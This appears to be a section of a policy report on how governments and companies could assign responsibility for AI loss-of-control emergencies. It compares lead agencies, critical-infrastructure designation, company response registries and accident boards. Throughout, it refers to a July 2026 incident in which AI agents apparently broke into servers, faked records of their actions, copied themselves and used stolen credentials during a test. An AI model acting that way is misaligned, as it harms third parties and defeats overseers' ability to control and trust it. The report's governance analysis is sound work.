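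Second opinions are much less useful if each agency can order a shutdown by itself. If six agencies look at a harmless event and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a rogue AI agent, the chance that at least one does so is about 26 per cent. If the agencies can only raise an alarm, the mistake leads to a few phone calls. If any of them can close a cloud region, the most nervous agency decides for everyone, and banks and hospitals could lose services they need.

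Overlap is therefore more useful for detecting an incident than for directing the response. Governments can give several agencies the same job and still put one in the lead, because overlap and coordination are separate choices. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn that confusing the two can lead to bad reforms. Several agencies could watch for the same danger and be required to share what they see, while only one has the power to order a stop.

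The agency that gives the order shouldn't be the only one to judge it afterwards. Similarly, under American workplace safety law, one agency sets standards and inspects workplaces, and an independent commission hears the case when an employer disputes a violation. Freeman and Rossi think this separation is worth preserving.

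## How could responsibility be assigned before an incident?

Researchers have proposed several ways to assign responsibility before an AI incident, but none covers all six functions. Most would settle who receives the warning or who coordinates the response. They do much less about who can order a stop, especially on servers abroad, and almost nothing about compensation.

### What an early proposal asked for

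*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical emergencies for the US government: an AI system escapes control after a company uses it to speed up its own research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, some of the company's employees can see the danger but don't know which official to call.

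The paper ends with ten recommendations. Washington has acted on few of those that concern emergencies.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies | None known. The FBI and CISA take reports of cyber incidents in general. |
| Government auditors based inside AI companies | None known. Companies choose which outsiders to let in. |
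| An emergency unit to forecast dangers and alert national security advisers | No dedicated unit. A White House task force coordinates AI policy. |
| Response plans with agreed triggers | No public federal plan for loss of control. Voluntary guidance since October. |
| Regular drills | CISA ran two exercises with companies in 2024. No regular series is known. |
| A clearer division of work between agencies | The 2016 division still applies. |

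Lawmakers have done more about definitions and reporting. Apollo Research notes that loss of control now appears in California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and a Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. China has made progress on planning. It drafted guidelines for generative AI services in December 2024 and published them nine months later, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation but found that it left open who would have the authority to carry it out.

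### A lead for each kind of crisis

The cheapest design gives each kind of AI crisis a lead institution in advance. Mengesha and colleagues recommend it on the basis of a British pilot study from the summer of 2026. Five researchers in Arcadia Impact's taskforce carried out the pilot, and the government had no part in it. They wanted to know what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whichever crisis arrives. They worked in five steps:

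1. They chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI.
2. For each class they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This was meant to avoid a library full of similar threats. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism.
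3. They listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use.
4. They took one capability and one scenario at a time and asked three questions. Does the scenario call for this capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also rated its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
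5. They checked which capabilities came out ahead under different strategies. A cautious government might want whatever helps in most scenarios, while another might insure only against the worst.

The researchers rated only 13 capabilities and judged that governments would have to prepare nearly all of them before an incident. The problem was worst for loss of control, where a government would need the capability but couldn't improvise it in 62 per cent of the combinations they rated. The figure for cyberattacks was lower, at 36 per cent, because cyber agencies already exist.

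Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every strategy. This is the main argument for naming a lead authority now, since a government could do so before deciding which risks worry it most. But mobilising institutions could decide the outcome in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model could do so in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. A lead authority would therefore help in many crises but would seldom be enough without some way to stop the system.

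The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are shaky. A full study would require several ratings for each of the 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, ideally from several raters. They also tried using language models as raters, which would save a lot of time, but nobody has yet checked the models' ratings against those of experts.

The proposal is incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues don't say which institution should lead in which crisis, and they deliberately leave out the triggers. The lead institution would have only its existing powers. The researchers expect the cost to be close to zero. They also suggest another cheap step, checking whom officials could work with in an emergency among AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators.

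A crisis may also belong to more than one class. The test scenario is both a loss of control and a cyberattack, so a government with a different lead for each could spend the first hours arguing about which class it belongs to. In the pilot, scenarios within one class differed from each other about as much as scenarios in different classes, so the class may be a poor guide to what the response will need.

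A government could name one body in advance as the default lead, which would take charge at once and hand over later if another body is better placed. In Britain, the Cabinet Office already decides which body leads when more than one could. An imperfect choice of lead probably does less harm than a delay, provided the lead can call on the other bodies' experts.

### AI as critical infrastructure

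*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A presidential memorandum would give it a sector risk management agency, as banks and hospitals already have.

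Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, thinks that agency should be CISA. She told CyberScoop, for its article *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, that CISA already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors and is used to problems that spread from one industry to another.

The designation wouldn't depend on an incident. Once it was in place, AI companies would have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours under a 2022 law. That duty takes effect only through a detailed rule, which CISA had to postpone from 2025 to 2026. The law covers incidents that a company suffers, so it would fit the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own Artifactory server better than their attack on Hugging Face.

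CISA would gain a regular channel to AI companies and a role in writing security standards, but no power to switch a model off. ARI also wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force to inspect AI data centres and develop enforceable standards. Taxpayers would pay much of the cost. Companies in a designated sector can get threat intelligence and help with incidents, often free, according to CyberScoop.

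The plan is mainly about protecting AI companies from attackers. ARI worries about spies who steal model weights, saboteurs who corrupt training data, and flaws in one popular model that spread to everything built on it. These are real dangers, and Iranian drones have already hit Amazon data centres. But in July 2026 the AI company was the source of the attack. An agency whose job is to support the industry might find it awkward to treat one of its members as the problem.

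In 2024 the Biden administration also refused similar requests to create new sectors for space and for the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biology. Officials said space systems were already part of many sectors and the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI poses unique risks that no existing agency is able to manage. This answers the bioeconomy comparison well but the space comparison less well, because the report's own examples, from fraud detection at banks to power grid maintenance, show that AI is part of many sectors too.

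Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects departments to fight over control. The Commerce and Treasury departments have led much of the administration's AI policy, and every department would have to accept CISA as the lead. A designation might also change little in practice. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, said the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". Congress's auditor, the GAO, similarly found that the sector agencies had all submitted their first assessments of AI risks, but none of the assessments was complete (*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, 2024).

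ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026, may offer a quicker route. It lets CISA call companies together at short notice and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore bring in OpenAI or Anthropic without waiting for the other departments to agree on a new sector. Kolasky isn't sure the programme will work better than the arrangements the administration scrapped in 2025.

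### A plan for loss of control

Somani and colleagues divide the work by type of organisation and name no overall lead. In their 2025 study for RAND, they also found no agreed thresholds for an emergency response.

- Governments would agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs. They would track large computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider compulsory reporting.
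- Developers would write escalation procedures and rehearse them. They would also prepare containment measures that work quickly and can be adapted to the situation.
- AI safety institutes and outside researchers would help develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

Developers would bear much of the cost. They would also hold most of the practical power, because they would be containing their own systems. That makes sense at the start of an incident, when nobody else knows the system as well.

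The plan would work badly against a system that had already spread. Somani and colleagues acknowledge that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and similar defences may not be enough. Models that anyone can download are even harder to contain, because no developer sees every copy. The researchers propose detecting problems earlier. Tracking computing resources would help if the system rented thousands of chips, but probably not if it used a few stolen accounts, as the agent in the test scenario does.

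Other researchers have proposed triggers that could serve as the missing thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs on a scale up to level 5. Level 2 covers a few isolated cases of worrying behaviour among models in use. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A government could tie each level to a response, perhaps using Gruetzemacher's three proposed severity classes.

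The July 2026 incident shows how hard such a scale could be to use. Some agents faked records of their actions, and they did measurable harm, which both suggest level 4. But the scale mostly describes models in everyday use, and OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test. Officials would need to decide before an incident whether the scale covers tests.

### Plans that companies file in advance

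Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, to which companies and agencies would submit their response plans before a crisis. An independent panel with rotating members would write crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would keep the plans, look for gaps and conflicts between them, and suggest changes. The plans could stay confidential.

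A cloud company might, for example, promise to suspend a developer's accounts in every country within 30 minutes if two of the developer's staff, named in advance, confirmed that they had lost control of an agent. The developer would then know whom to call, and the cloud company would know that the request hadn't come from someone with a stolen password.

The idea is that companies hold back partly because they don't know what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. When players were unsure how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they wanted it to succeed. Seeing one another's plans would remove some of the companies' uncertainty, but it wouldn't show them where the danger begins.

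A company that files a good plan could get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or a better chance of government contracts. It might also post a bond, a sum it would lose if it didn't act when its own trigger was met. The design does not specify who would receive the money. If it went to the people harmed, the registry would be the only one of these designs that helped compensate them.

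Companies can also weaken their promises when competition gets tougher. Mengesha and colleagues point to the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which makes any slowdown depend on evidence of what its rivals are doing. Others may file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Mengesha accepts that a registry can't guarantee compliance, but argues that starting with an imperfect one is better than waiting for a perfect one, because institutions need practice. A first version would need only some scenarios, a few willing companies, a reviewer and regular exercises.

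The exercises are the best part of this proposal because they would show whether anyone responds when called. The bonds are less reliable because a company that joins voluntarily can leave before it has to pay. The government would probably have to require bonds for something companies want, such as public contracts.

RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises to propose roles for business and civil society where governments don't act. Its suggestions include using markets and business networks to reward safer behaviour.

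### One authority to coordinate and keep the evidence

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) is mostly about how OpenAI's agents organised themselves, but Simon also argues that the organisations responsible for them failed to coordinate and need a designated authority, standing arrangements and shared evidence. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, draws on disaster research and spent years studying how people communicate when their usual channels fail.

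Under the proposal, AI developers, cloud companies and regulators would agree on a common definition of a reportable incident. They would keep the records of any incident that met it and give independent investigators access on terms fixed in advance. In earlier work on cyberattacks against states, Simon proposed treating an attack as a disaster once its consequences passed a threshold, and the same approach could apply to AI incidents. The proposal does not specify which body would be the authority, who would pay for it or whether it could issue orders.

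The emphasis on evidence is the most useful part, because an agreed rule on keeping records would mean investigators didn't have to rely on each company's choices. OpenAI, for example, allowed METR's investigators to quote only 30 short passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and has since deactivated and encrypted the main model.

Simon offers a precedent from emergency services, in which Israeli and Jordanian responders developed a joint procedure for using social media in an earthquake. In a cross-border exercise, the rescue team that used social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties, compared with 86.36 per cent for the team using only conventional methods. Those percentages would fit 21 and 19 people out of 22, so the difference may be only two people. The exercise also tested a means of communication, so it provides little evidence about whether a coordinating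 authority would help.

AI companies have less reason to cooperate than rescuers on both sides of a border, who want to find the same survivors. The companies compete with each other and may be defendants in court after an incident, so their lawyers could object to sharing anything. A procedure that requires consensus also lets the most reluctant company set the terms. The companies could start with the duties they would find easiest to accept, such as saving logs for a fixed period, and let the law settle who can access them. But even saving logs might need to be compulsory for any company that wants its records to stay sealed.

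### Accident investigators for AI

Aviation separates accident investigation from enforcement. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The transport department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them.

The board lets airlines and manufacturers take part in an investigation because it needs their expertise, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers. American law also bars the board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, although the investigators' factual reports are admissible. METR and Redwood Research had some of the same access when they examined OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI set the terms.

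Küsters suggests this model for AI, but it is unclear whether the EU's AI Office could do the work with its current mandate and staff. A good reason to choose another body is that the AI Office can now fine developers, so their engineers may be less frank with it.

In American aviation, pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no regulatory role and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main decisions in designing an incident reporting system for AI.

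The US government has tried something similar for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, examined several major incidents, including the theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud, but it had no power to demand evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. If Congress created an AI board by law, it would be harder to abolish and could compel companies to cooperate.

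It would also cost more than the government now spends on AI testing. The transportation board has roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million a year, compared with $10 million for CAISI. Taxpayers could pay, or Congress could charge developers a levy.

Aviation authorities aim to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within a year, and they can make urgent recommendations even sooner. An AI developer may replace a model several times in a year, so a final report may come too late to be useful. But many lessons from July, such as who may restart a test after a break-in, don't depend on a particular model.

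The shortage of evidence is harder to fix. Large aircraft must carry recorders designed to survive a crash, but no equivalent rule covers AI agents. The board would need the kind of record-keeping duty that Simon proposes, because otherwise the logs might be gone before it could investigate.

Aviation's international rules would help with an incident that crossed borders. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can each send a representative. But in the test scenario, the incident happened in both Germany and Britain, and most of the evidence would be in California. Germany and Britain would have to agree on a joint investigation, and the United States would have to promise access to the records.

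### What experts thought would work

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 24 experts in the United States. In a Delphi study, experts rate a set of options, see the rest of the group's answers and then rate the options again. These experts considered 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

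The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they became more doubtful about feasibility as the rounds went on. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards most favorably. Compulsory audits, compulsory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors received the worst ratings. The experts also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

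On this evidence, the registry has the best prospects of the designs, because companies could start it without a new law. An accident board might benefit from protections for people who disclose problems. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal "safe harbors" that would shield researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws. A legal power to order shutdowns looks closer to the strict rules that the experts disliked.

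But the study is a weak guide to what governments should do now. The experts answered in January and February 2025, before California, New York and Illinois had passed their reporting laws and well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They were judging ways to prevent a catastrophe rather than deciding who should respond to one. A low feasibility score may also reflect politics more than merit. OpenAI asked for a tougher Californian law in August 2026, which suggests that the politics can change quickly after an incident.

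### The test scenario under each design

The table assumes that every government or company named in a design has adopted it and that no other law has changed.

| Function | Lead for each crisis | AI as critical infrastructure | Loss-of-control plan | Company registry | Coordinating authority | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the warning | Yes, the lead in each country | Yes, CISA, but only for the United States | Partly. Governments would still have to choose an office. | Partly. Companies' plans could say whom they will call. | Yes, the authority | Partly, for near misses |
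| Declaring an emergency | Partly. The lead could ask ministers to do it. | No | Partly. It calls for criteria but names no one to apply them. | Partly. Each company acts on its own trigger. | Partly, if members agree on a threshold | No |
| Ordering a stop | No new power | No new power | No. The developer contains its own system. | Partly. Companies promise to act. | No | No |
| Coordinating the response | Yes, within each country | Partly, within the United States | No lead | Partly. The plans fit together, but nobody directs them. | Yes, among its members | No |
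| Investigating | No | No | No | No | Partly. Investigators get the evidence. | Yes |
| Securing compensation | No | No | No | Only if victims receive forfeited bonds | No | No |
| *Servers in Ireland and Singapore* | The host country must help | CISA can only ask | Only those the developer can still control | Yes, if the cloud company's plan covers them | Only if the cloud company or host country has joined | Only if the host country shares evidence |
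| *Companies outside the agreement* | The lead can only ask | Foreign companies stay outside | They can ignore the advice | They have promised nothing | They owe it nothing | The board can compel those within its country |

If all five countries adopted the first design, the developer would have five leads to call. That would still be better than guessing, because each lead would know its counterparts. But nobody would be in charge of all five, and the American lead might have little reason to hurry while the victims were in Europe. If the countries agreed on a threshold for involving one another, the American lead would have to notify the others once an incident crossed it, but the agreement would not put any of them in command.

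Chatham House wants international organisations to prepare crisis protocols. These wouldn't need a treaty, but they couldn't force a data centre operator in Singapore to stop anything.

The registry works better for servers abroad because it relies on the cloud companies' contracts with the developer rather than on an official's legal authority in each country. But the companies' promises wouldn't necessarily cover other customers' accounts that the agent had entered with stolen credentials.

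Suppose the agent had also copied itself to a small hosting company in Singapore that had never heard of the registry. The developer would have no contract with that company, and the American and European authorities would have no direct power over it. Someone would have to persuade the Singaporean government or a court there to act, and none of these designs makes anyone responsible for asking.
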